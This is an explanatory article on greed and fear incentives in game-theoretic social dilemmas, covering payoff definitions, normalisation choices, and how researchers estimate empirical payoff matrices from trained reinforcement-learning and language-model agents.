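# Greed and fear in multi-agent social dilemmas: measuring them in trained agents and telling them apart from learned behaviour

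## What greed and fear mean in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each participant can gain, or protect itself, by not cooperating, although all of them do better if all cooperate. For example, when fishing crews share a stock, each crew earns more by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. Game theorists call the uncooperative choice defection and distinguish two reasons for it. A participant may defect because it stands to gain at the expense of a partner who cooperates (greed), or because it stands to lose if it cooperates and the partner does not (fear). Psychologists and economists first used these terms for people. Computer scientists now also use them for artificial agents, both programs that learn a game by trial and error and language models that read a description of the game and pick a move.

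Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who helped introduce the term "social dilemma" in 1980, reserved it for situations in which defecting gives the better outcome whatever the others do. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) uses a broader definition, which requires only that defecting is sometimes tempting and that everyone ends up worse off if everyone defects. The broader definition includes games with only greed or only fear.

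### The four payoffs and the three standard games

When two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting, an agent can receive one of four payoffs:

- T (temptation), for defecting on a partner who cooperates
- R (reward), for mutual cooperation
- P (punishment), for mutual defection
- S (the sucker's payoff), for cooperating with a partner who defects

The game is a social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy four conditions, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, adopted for the study of learning agents:

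1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition for a social dilemma is that at least one of two incentives, greed and fear, must be positive. The greed incentive is T − R, the amount an agent gains by defecting when its partner cooperates. The fear incentive is P − S, the amount it saves by defecting when its partner defects. Either can be negative, which favours cooperating.

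The third condition limits how large the greed incentive can be. It can be rearranged as (T − R) − (P − S) < R − P. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) fixes R at 3 and P at 1 and describes each game by its levels of greed and fear alone. Greed in its version of Chicken must stay below 1, the limit this inequality gives when the fear incentive is −1.

Three games are the standard examples. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive on (defect). In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both take part, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects can stay silent or testify against the other. The payoffs below are typical.

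| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive (T − R) | Fear incentive (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Chicken has only greed. A driver who expects the other to swerve does best by driving on, but a driver who expects the other to drive on does best by swerving, because losing face is better than crashing. The Stag Hunt has only fear. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a hunter whose partner deserts is left hunting it alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on learning agents with unequal payoffs, sorts the games this way, according to whether greed, fear or both satisfy the fourth condition. Chicken is also called the Snowdrift or Hawk-Dove game, and the Stag Hunt is also called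 the Assurance or Trust dilemma. A game with neither incentive, often called Harmony, is not a dilemma.

Authors sometimes mix up the labels. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), which has language models play all three games in groups of three, describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as "a dilemma of greed", but its example payoffs include P = 1 and S = 0, which give a fear incentive of 1. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) defines both incentives as above, but in an aside it reverses two of the games, listing the Stag Hunt as the game without fear and Snowdrift as the game without greed.

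### When defecting pays

Which incentive matters to an agent depends on what its partner is going to do. Suppose the agent believes that the partner will cooperate with probability p. Defecting then brings pT + (1 − p)P on average, and cooperating brings pR + (1 − p)S. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected gain from defecting:

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

An agent's expected gain from defecting rather than cooperating is the greed incentive weighted by the chance that its partner cooperates, plus the fear incentive weighted by the chance that the partner defects. This formula assumes that the two agents move at the same time and meet only once, and that the agent cares only about its own payoff.

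For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, the gain from defecting is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. It is always positive, rising from 1 if the other player is certain to defect to 2 if it is certain to cooperate, so a payoff-maximising agent defects whatever it expects the other player to do. How much of the gain comes from greed depends heavily on p. At p = 0.9, the greed term supplies 1.8 of the 1.9 total. At p = 0.1, it supplies 0.2 of 1.1, and fear supplies the rest. The two terms are equal at p = 1/3.

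In the other two games, the better choice depends on p, the probability the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, the gain from defecting is −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, which is positive only if p is below 1/2. In Chicken, it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. So a payoff-maximising agent defects in the Stag Hunt when it thinks its partner will probably defect, and in Chicken when it thinks its partner will probably cooperate.

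The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs chosen. If the sucker's payoff in the Stag Hunt falls from 0 to −2, the fear incentive rises from 1 to 3 and the gain from defecting becomes 3 − 4p. Defecting then has the higher expected payoff for any p below 3/4. An agent that is 70 per cent sure its partner will cooperate would therefore cooperate in the first version and defect in the second, even though its belief is the same in both.

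### Comparing games with different payoffs

A greed incentive of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the game's payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above by ten raises the greed incentive from 2 to 20 and the fear incentive from 1 to 10, but it doesn't change how attractive each choice is relative to the other. In standard game theory, payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent preferences. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, doesn't change those preferences. Raw differences from two games are therefore comparable only if the games share a scale.

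The usual remedy is to divide by some other difference between payoffs. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (Arefin, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) divides both incentives by R − P, the amount that mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection. For T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this gives a normalised greed of 2/2 = 1 and a normalised fear of 1/2 = 0.5. Infinitely many sets of payoffs share any given pair of values. For example, payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, or of 105, 103, 101 and 100, also give 1 and 0.5.

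Setting R to 1 and P to 0 from the start has the same effect. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, so neither greed nor fear can exceed the gain from mutual cooperation. In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) point out that most research on social dilemmas stays inside this region, although on their map it covers only a sixth of the games in which both incentives are positive. Their map instead divides greed and fear by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which keeps both measures between −1 and 1. They take this divisor from Ahn and colleagues, whose experiment with four Prisoner's Dilemmas, *Cooperation in PD Games* (2001), found that normalised greed and fear were important predictors of what people chose.

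The choice of divisor can change the conclusion. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses eight games designed for experiments on people, and two of them show this well.

| Measure | Game A (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90) | Game B (T = 600, R = 500, P = 400, S = 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Greed, raw (T − R) | 100 | 100 |
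| Greed divided by R − P | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Greed divided by T − S | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Greed divided by T | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fear, raw (P − S) | 110 | 220 |
| Fear divided by R − P | 0.37 | 2.20 |
| Fear divided by T − S | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Fear divided by P | 0.55 | 0.55 |

From Game A to Game B, greed triples, rises by a fifth or stays the same, depending on the divisor, and all three results are valid. Dividing by R − P measures the temptation to defect relative to the value of cooperation, which is much lower in Game B.

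Gächter and colleagues mainly use the percentage measures, which divide greed by T and fear by P. These have two drawbacks for comparing games. First, although multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves them unchanged, adding a number does not. Adding 100 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above lowers the greed percentage from 40 to about 2, though the strategic position is the same. Second, they divide greed and fear by different numbers, so they cannot replace T − R and P − S in the formula for the gain from defecting. Dividing both by a common number such as R − P preserves the sign of that gain, and hence the threshold for p.

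Rescaling the payoffs leaves a game unchanged in theory, but actual agents may play it differently. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each against a copy of itself, and multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Before scaling, the payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which makes normalised greed 0.5 and normalised fear 1 at every factor. All five models changed how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied least, between 37 and 45 per cent, and Grok 4.20's varied most, between 27 and 91 per cent. The largest shifts came at the smallest payoffs, and some models' rates moved in opposite directions.

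The prediction of no change assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties, but the prompts also included a story about a criminal interrogation and a line telling each model that it was cooperative or selfish. Han and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. Still, a model's cooperation rate changed by as much as 64 points while greed and fear, properly normalised, stayed the same.

### Incentive, motive and learned habit

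"The agent defected out of greed" can mean three things. It can mean that the agent stood to gain by exploiting a cooperator, which is a claim about incentives and depends only on the payoffs. It can mean that the agent defected because of that gain, which attributes a motive to it. Or it can mean that training with such an incentive left the agent with a habit of defecting, which may persist even when defecting no longer benefits it.

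Kitts and colleagues use "greed" and "fear" only in the first sense, for the payoff differences, and expressly set aside any thought or feeling that the English words suggest. This suits their simulation, in which agents copy their most successful neighbour. Gächter and colleagues, similarly, use sums of money as payoffs and make no claim about how money relates to what a person values overall.

Authors who use "greed" and "fear" to mean motives usually define them by what the agent expects of others. In *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, Li and Mifune (2023) call non-cooperation fear-based when someone expects the others not to cooperate and wants to avoid exploitation, and greed-based when someone expects the others to cooperate and wants to exploit them. These definitions fit the formula above. In one of their scenarios, the last of four players keeps all of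 the money after watching the other three put theirs into a common pool. For that player, p is 1 and the fear term vanishes, so of the two motives only greed can explain the choice. A player who moves first doesn't know what the others will do and could be acting from either motive.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) applies the terms greed and fear to learning agents. It attributes the motivation to defect to fear of a defecting opponent, or to greed when an agent anticipates that the opponent might cooperate. Whether a trained agent anticipates anything depends on the agent and can't be determined from the payoff matrix.

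An incentive can be present without the matching motive. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* argues this about a "Fear Dilemma" that Simpson had built earlier to test whether fear makes women defect. The experiments did not support the hypothesis, which the paper explains by the lack of any real risk of exploitation in the game. In a symmetric game whose greed incentive is zero or negative, for example, the payoffs can include a fear incentive, but the partner gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, so a player has little reason to expect exploitation.

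An agent may not value the payoffs as the matrix states them. Van Lange and colleagues describe a theory that people transform the given matrix into an "effective" one that reflects what they care about, such as the other person's outcome or the long term. For example, if a player in the Stag Hunt wants only to finish ahead of its partner, its effective payoff is its own payoff minus the partner's. This is 3 for defecting on a cooperator, −3 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 when both do the same. Defecting now gains 3 whatever the partner does, although the greed incentive in the given matrix is −1. It would be a mistake to describe this player as afraid because the Stag Hunt is a game of fear.

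Learned habit is the least familiar of these ideas, and it needs some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a method of training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that depends on what happened. In a simple matrix game the reward is just the payoff. The agent acts according to its policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into its next action. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward over time become more likely. When researchers switch the learning off and go on testing the agent, they are working with a frozen policy. (Specialists also call a policy "greedy" if it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. That usage has no connection with T − R.)

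The reward shapes the policy during training, but the trained policy need not represent the reward or the partner. Leibo and colleagues note in passing that this type of learning is a candidate theory of how animals form habits.

Suppose an agent has learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Researchers then freeze its policy, lower T to 2 and raise S to 2. The greed and fear incentives are now both −1, so defecting earns the agent 1 less than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If its observations do not include the payoffs, the frozen policy cannot detect the change and will go on defecting. The incentives of the old game may well explain how the policy came to defect, but in the new game the agent neither gains by defecting against a cooperator nor avoids a loss by defecting against a defector.

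## Estimating greed and fear from two trained agents

Most games that researchers use to train agents don't specify the payoffs T, R, P and S in advance, as a matrix game does. An episode may last a thousand steps, and the action an agent takes at each step, such as moving, turning or shooting, is not cooperation or defection by itself. To find the greed and fear incentives in such a game, researchers let trained policies play each other and record what each one earns.

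Leibo and colleagues introduced this procedure with two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. They call such games sequential social dilemmas, meaning social dilemmas played over many steps, in which cooperating and defecting are policies rather than single moves.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a small grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits give no reward, so firing can only benefit an agent indirectly, by leaving it alone with the apples.

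Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agents learned separately, each treating the other as part of its environment. Training ran for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training and persisted.

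In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the size of the bonus for a joint capture, and increasing either led to more joint captures. The wolves cooperated in two ways. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

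### The procedure, step by step

1. **Choose a behaviour to count.** For Gathering, this is the number of times an agent fires its beam, divided by the time both agents are in play. For Wolfpack, it is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which is 0 if they always capture together and 1 if they always capture alone.
2. **Set two thresholds.** A policy that scores below the lower one counts as cooperative, and a policy that scores above the upper one counts as defecting. Policies in between count as neither.
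3. **Train agents under conditions that produce each kind.** In Gathering, plentiful apples and short removals produced the cooperative policies, and scarce apples and long removals produced the defecting ones. In Wolfpack, a large radius and bonus produced cooperators, and a small radius and bonus produced defectors.
4. **Let the policies play each other.** Draw two policies from each set and play an episode of every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and a cooperator with a defector in both positions.
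5. **Average the returns.** A return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode. Two cooperators supply values for R and two defectors supply values for P. In a mixed pair, the defector's return goes to T and the cooperator's to S. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
6. **Classify the game.** Check the four conditions for a social dilemma, then plot the fear incentive P − S on the horizontal axis and the greed incentive T − R on the vertical axis. Among games that meet the other conditions, Prisoner's Dilemmas lie at the upper right, Chicken at the upper left and Stag Hunts at the lower right.

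The table of four averages is called the empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues estimated one for each game setting they tested. They sorted the policies by training conditions and gave no numerical thresholds.

### The formal definition

The definition starts from a Markov game, in which the current state and the players' actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the games here, each player sees only part of the state. Let V(s; π, π′) be the reward a player can expect in total if the game starts in state s, the player follows policy π and its partner follows π′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts γ to the power t times its face value. For a cooperative policy πC and a defecting policy πD, the four payoffs are

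- R(s) = V(s; πC, πC)
- P(s) = V(s; πD, πD)
- S(s) = V(s; πC, πD)
- T(s) = V(s; πD, πC)

A sequential social dilemma is a triple (M, ΠC, ΠD), where M is a Markov game and ΠC and ΠD are disjoint sets of policies that count as cooperation and defection. The triple qualifies if the payoffs from some state s satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma.

The definition includes the two sets of policies, so Gathering is a social dilemma only with respect to a particular choice of cooperators and defectors. The two sets need not cover every possible policy. Leibo and colleagues explain that this is because cooperativeness in a long game is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to impose a cut-off.

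### Which games came out

In Gathering, most settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three standard games, depending on the setting. Both environments also had settings that were not social dilemmas.

Leibo and colleagues describe greed in Gathering as the temptation to remove the rival with the beam and take all the apples, and fear as the danger of being removed by a defecting rival. They explain that P exceeds S because two defectors usually take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector never has time alone with them.

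On this account, greed and fear in Gathering have much the same source. An agent that fires at its rival gets time alone with the apples, whether the rival is peaceful or aggressive. P − S is still a fear incentive by definition, but part of it comes from taking apples without competition, which sounds more like greed in everyday language.

The matrix also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both yield a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a larger neural network made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

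### A worked example, with sampling error

Suppose that someone follows the procedure for a game like Gathering and obtains these averages, which are invented for illustration:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 30 | S = 10 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 38 | P = 18 |

The greed incentive is 38 − 30 = 8 and the fear incentive is 18 − 10 = 8. The other conditions also hold, because 30 is more than both 18 and 10, and 2 × 30 = 60 is more than 38 + 10 = 48. The game looks like a clear Prisoner's Dilemma.

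Suppose each average has a standard error of 3, meaning that the estimate typically misses the true value by about 3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two cells is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the greed incentive is 8 ± 8.3, or −0.3 to 16.3, and the interval for fear is the same. Both intervals include zero, so the true game could be Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

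One can gauge how likely each class is by drawing new matrices at random around the estimates, with normally distributed errors of this size. About 89 per cent are Prisoner's Dilemmas, 3 per cent are Stag Hunts and 2 per cent are Chicken. Another 5 per cent fail the third condition, because taking turns at exploiting each other would pay more than steady cooperation. That condition is the most sensitive to error because it counts R twice, which doubles R's error.

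The procedure is a form of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which builds game models from simulations. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys several of the field's methods for this problem, including the bootstrap. For each cell, the researcher draws returns at random, with replacement, from those already recorded, until there are as many as in the original sample. Averaging each cell's draws gives a new matrix, and repeating this many times shows how often the conclusion changes.

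Another method fixes the number of episodes in advance. If returns lie within a range of width c, then estimating k payoffs to within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes at most

c² ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples for each pairing. In the example, an error below 4 in every cell would guarantee that a measured difference of 8 had the right sign. With returns between 0 and 60, four payoffs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 571 samples. Such bounds are cautious. In an auction example with 20 samples per cell, Wellman and colleagues found that the estimates were much more accurate than the bound implied.

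Running more episodes reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness in play. Quadrupling them would halve the standard errors in the example, and the interval for greed would shrink to between 3.8 and 12.2. But if every episode used the same two cooperators and two defectors, the estimates would be precise for those four policies and weak evidence about others trained in the same way. To generalise to the two sets, a researcher has to train many policies separately and treat each policy, rather than each episode, as the unit of sampling.

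In mixed pairs, T and S come from the same episodes. If a defector happens to collect more apples than usual, its partner probably collects fewer. The estimate of T is then too high and the estimate of S too low, which raises both the greed and fear estimates. Resampling whole episodes, rather than each cell separately, preserves this correlation.

### Choices that change the answer

Beam use is a rough measure of aggression, because an agent that fires constantly and misses scores higher than one that removes its rival with two accurate shots. The Wolfpack measure has a different weakness, which is that it depends on both wolves. A wolf that waits beside the prey for a partner that never comes may get the same score as one that never waits.

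In some games, the most obvious behaviour does not separate cooperative policies from defecting ones. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied Clean Up, in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. Both kinds of policy tended to clean the river, but the cooperative ones typically started cleaning at a lower level of pollution.

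The estimates depend on the thresholds used to classify agents as cooperators or defectors. Suppose the agents in the invented example include a middle group, which fires only at a rival that comes very close. Against a cooperator, such an agent earns 29 and the cooperator earns 22. Two agents from the middle group earn 25 each. If a researcher counts this group as the defectors, the greed incentive is 29 − 30 = −1 and the fear incentive is 25 − 22 = 3. The game is now classified as a Stag Hunt, although its rules and the cooperators have not changed.

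Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, replace the two classes with a scale. They train one cooperative and one defecting policy, then mix the two policies' action probabilities. A policy with a cooperation degree of 0.6 gives the cooperative policy a weight of 0.6 and the defecting one 0.4. Any two policies with different degrees can then supply a payoff matrix. The degrees only rank the policies, so 0.6 is more cooperative than 0.3 but not twice as cooperative. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each player a separate degree of cooperation, from 0 to 1, towards every other player.

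A scale solves the problem of policies that are neither cooperative nor defecting, but greed and fear are then no longer single numbers, because each pair of degrees has its own T − R and P − S. These can differ in sign, as they do between the middle group and the full defectors in the example.

Cooperators and defectors trained in different environments may differ in more than aggression. A cooperator trained where apples were plentiful may be bad at finding scarce ones. If the test game has few apples, this lowers R and S, the two payoffs that cooperators receive, and so inflates the estimates of both greed and fear. Part of the apparent gain from defecting would then come from being better at collecting apples.

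Wang and colleagues change the rewards rather than the environment, because changing the environment requires a thorough understanding of the game and access to its code. During training, each agent receives its own reward plus a fraction of its partner's. The fraction ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that values both rewards equally. This keeps the environment the same for both kinds of policy, although agents with different rewards may still learn different skills.

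Policies that learned together can adapt to each other's habits. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this by running the same training several times and pairing agents from different runs. In Laser Tag, where agents earn points by hitting each other, these pairs earned between 34 and 72 per cent less than pairs that had trained together, depending on the map. In a version of Gathering, the loss was only 0.3 per cent, but that version had no tagging, which is the part of the game that requires an agent to respond to its rival.

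A loss of this size could distort an empirical payoff matrix. Suppose that R = 30 in the invented example came from cooperators that had trained together, and that cooperators that were strangers to each other would earn 34 per cent less. R would then be about 20, and the greed incentive would be about 18 instead of 8. Mixed pairs normally consist of strangers, so a fair comparison needs strangers in every cell of the matrix.

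**The starting state.** The definition requires only that the game is a dilemma from some states. An experiment usually averages over the starting positions the game generates, which can hide incentives with opposite signs. For example, if the greed incentive is 20 from the starting position in half of the episodes and −4 in the other half, the average is 8.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps ahead is weighted at 37 per cent. Firing at a rival takes time now and brings apples later, so measured greed can be lower in a matrix of discounted returns than in one of total returns from the same episodes.

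An empirical game normally covers only a small part of what an agent could do, as Wellman and colleagues stress. T − R is the gain from switching to the sampled defecting policies, but an untested policy might gain more against the same cooperators. A negative estimate therefore shows only that the sampled defectors would not benefit, though a positive one, if accurate, does show that a temptation exists.

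### How later work has used the method

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) applied the procedure to a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together earn 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. The experiment used eight versions of the game, which had the same rewards but differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag moved randomly or towards the nearest agent.

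In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they learned to gather plants almost exclusively. Yasir and colleagues used the agents from these three versions as the defectors. To produce cooperators for the same versions, they first trained agents with no reward for plants, then restored the reward and continued training. They averaged each cell of the matrix over 5,000 episodes. The figures below average their results for the two players.

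| Version (stag moves randomly) | R | T | S | P | Greed incentive | Fear incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as designed | 25 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −23 | 3 |
| Agents and stag start in fixed places | 15.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −13.3 | 1.6 |
| Agents start in random places | 10.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −8.9 | 1.4 |
| Agents and stag start in random places | 8.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −6.5 | 1.5 |

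All three estimated games are Stag Hunts, as intended, but their incentives are much weaker than those in the designed rewards. The cooperators did not always hunt successfully, even with each other, so R is well below 25. S is above −1, which suggests that cooperators with an unhelpful partner sometimes ate plants instead. The estimates depend on both the game's rewards and how well these policies carry out their strategies.

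The greed and fear estimates also fail to explain why agents defected. The formula for the expected gain from defecting implies that the cooperative policies have the higher expected return once the chance of a cooperative partner exceeds 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the version. Yet ordinary training led agents to the plants in all three versions. Yasir and colleagues conclude that games of the same class can lead agents to very different behaviour, and attribute the difference to the complexity of the environment.

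Willis and colleagues question whether researchers can tell from a game's design that it is a dilemma. They describe cooperation as a matter of degree and hard to assess, and they obtain cooperative policies by having agents share their rewards. In two of their three games, they used these policies as cooperators and selfishly trained policies as defectors, and found that both games were dilemmas.

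The third, Externality Mushrooms, did not. Agents generally earned more with the cooperative policies, even though red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. The supposed defectors had trained from scratch with all five players present and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. The cooperators had trained with a gradually increasing number of players, which let them learn the delayed benefit of green mushrooms. Sorting agents by behaviour alone would have labelled the defectors selfish, although they would have earned more by switching to the cooperative policy.

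Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) later applied this approach to language models in *OpenSocialJax*. They created both kinds of player by giving one model, GPT-6-Luna, different instructions. They told cooperators that they cared about the whole group, and defectors that they cared only about their own score. They ran each mix of players in groups of five with three random seeds, then drew Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs for cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. They found both greed and fear in a harvesting game, but only greed in a cleaning game.

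Classifying players by their instructions avoids the need for thresholds, but a player's label may not match its behaviour. In the cleaning game, for example, the defectors' instructions do not forbid cleaning, so a defector that cleans to get apples still counts as a defector.

Other work has kept the framework with few changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still describes the way to connect long games with matrix games as sorting policies into two classes and estimating their payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* extends the definition to unequal agents by counting greed or fear as present only if it holds for both agents. Gathering is also still in use, for example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses it to test policies that language models write.

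### The incentive and the individual policy

Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear in Gathering "motivations". Their summary for a general audience, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), says that as apples become scarce, agents learn that attacking the rival can be worthwhile. Both descriptions suggest that agents weigh the benefits of attacking. But the matrix compares average returns between two sets of policies, and no agent in the experiment made that comparison.

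A Gathering agent chooses among eight actions at each step, such as moving forward or firing. It never chooses between the cooperative and defecting sets of policies, and it has no access to the payoff matrix. Some of the matches used for the estimates also have no equivalent in its training. T comes from pairing a defecting policy, trained among scarce apples, with a cooperative one, trained among plentiful apples. The defecting policy learned alongside a different partner, which was also adapting to scarcity. A large T − R therefore does not establish that the policy learned to fire because it gained from exploiting that kind of cooperator.

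Two different policies could also produce the same matrix. One might fire whenever another agent comes into view. The other might track whether its rival has been aggressive, and fire at peaceful rivals to get their apples and at aggressive ones to protect itself. If both policies earned 38 against cooperators and 18 against defectors, and cooperators earned 10 against them, the greed and fear incentives would both be 8 for each policy, although only the second policy distinguishes peaceful rivals from aggressive ones.

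## Measuring greed and fear in groups and between unequal agents

Four payoffs describe a symmetric game between two agents, but five agents have 32 combinations of choices, each with five payoffs. Researchers simplify this by assuming that an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many others cooperate. Two curves, one for cooperating and one for defecting, can then replace the payoff matrix.

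### Payoff curves and the Schelling diagram

Let N be the number of agents and k the number of other agents who cooperate, from 0 to N − 1. C(k) is the payoff for cooperating when k others cooperate, and D(k) is the payoff for defecting. A graph of C(k) and D(k) against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to any number of agents. In the notation above, their conditions are:

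1. C(N − 1) > D(0): mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small enough (fear), or when k is large enough (greed), or both.

The gap D(k) − C(k) is the gain from defecting when k other agents cooperate. The natural choice for a group's fear incentive is the gap at the left end of the diagram, where nobody else cooperates. The natural choice for its greed incentive is the gap at the right end, where everybody else does. With two agents, these gaps are P − S and T − R, which match the earlier definitions.

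Papers differ in whether they count the agent itself among the cooperators. Hughes and colleagues define their curves by the total number of cooperators, including the agent, but their conditions make sense only if they exclude it. Their second condition, for example, refers to a cooperator's payoff in a group with zero cooperators. With two agents, including the agent would also make the greed test a comparison of T with S, which would wrongly find greed in the Stag Hunt. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) repeats the conditions in the same form. Here, k is the number of other agents that cooperate, which avoids the problem.

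The formula for the expected gain from defecting also applies to groups. If an agent assigns probability q(k) to exactly k others cooperating, its expected gain is the sum of q(k) × [D(k) − C(k)] over all k.

The conditions for groups have no counterpart to the two-agent condition 2R > T + S, which requires that two agents earn more by both cooperating than by taking turns defecting. A game can therefore qualify as a social dilemma even if the group as a whole earns most when some of its members defect.

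### Two public goods

Suppose five agents play a linear public goods game. Each has one unit and can keep it or give it to a common fund. The fund triples every unit and divides the result equally among all five, so each unit given brings every agent 0.6.

In a threshold public good, by contrast, the group gets nothing unless enough agents contribute. Suppose that contributing costs 1 and that every agent receives 2 if at least three of the five contribute. If fewer than three contribute, the contributors do not get their money back.

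| Others who give (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear good: payoff for giving | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Linear good: payoff for keeping | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| **Linear good: gain from keeping** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| Threshold good: payoff for giving | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold good: payoff for keeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
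| **Threshold good: gain from keeping** | **1** | **1** | **−1** | **1** | **1** |

In the linear public good, the payoff curves for keeping and giving are parallel. An agent that keeps its unit gains 0.4 however many others give, because it saves 1 and loses the 0.6 that its contribution would have returned to it. Greed and fear are therefore both 0.4, and the agent's expected gain from keeping is the same whatever it believes others will do. This means the game cannot be used to tell the two incentives apart.

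The threshold good does separate greed from fear. If fewer than two others give, the threshold is out of reach and a contributor loses 1 for nothing, so fear is the incentive to avoid that loss. If three or more others give, the good is provided without the agent's contribution, and greed is the incentive to save 1 by free-riding. The agent's contribution decides the outcome only when exactly two others give, and then giving earns 1 more than keeping.

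The expected gain from keeping is 1 − 2q(2), so giving is better only if the agent thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that exactly two others will give. If the agent expects each of the others to give independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly two give is at most 37.5 per cent, when that probability is 0.5. Such an agent therefore always keeps its unit, but the contributions of fear and greed to the expected gain depend on the probability. At 0.2, the fear cases contribute 0.82 and the greed cases 0.03. At 0.8, these figures are reversed.

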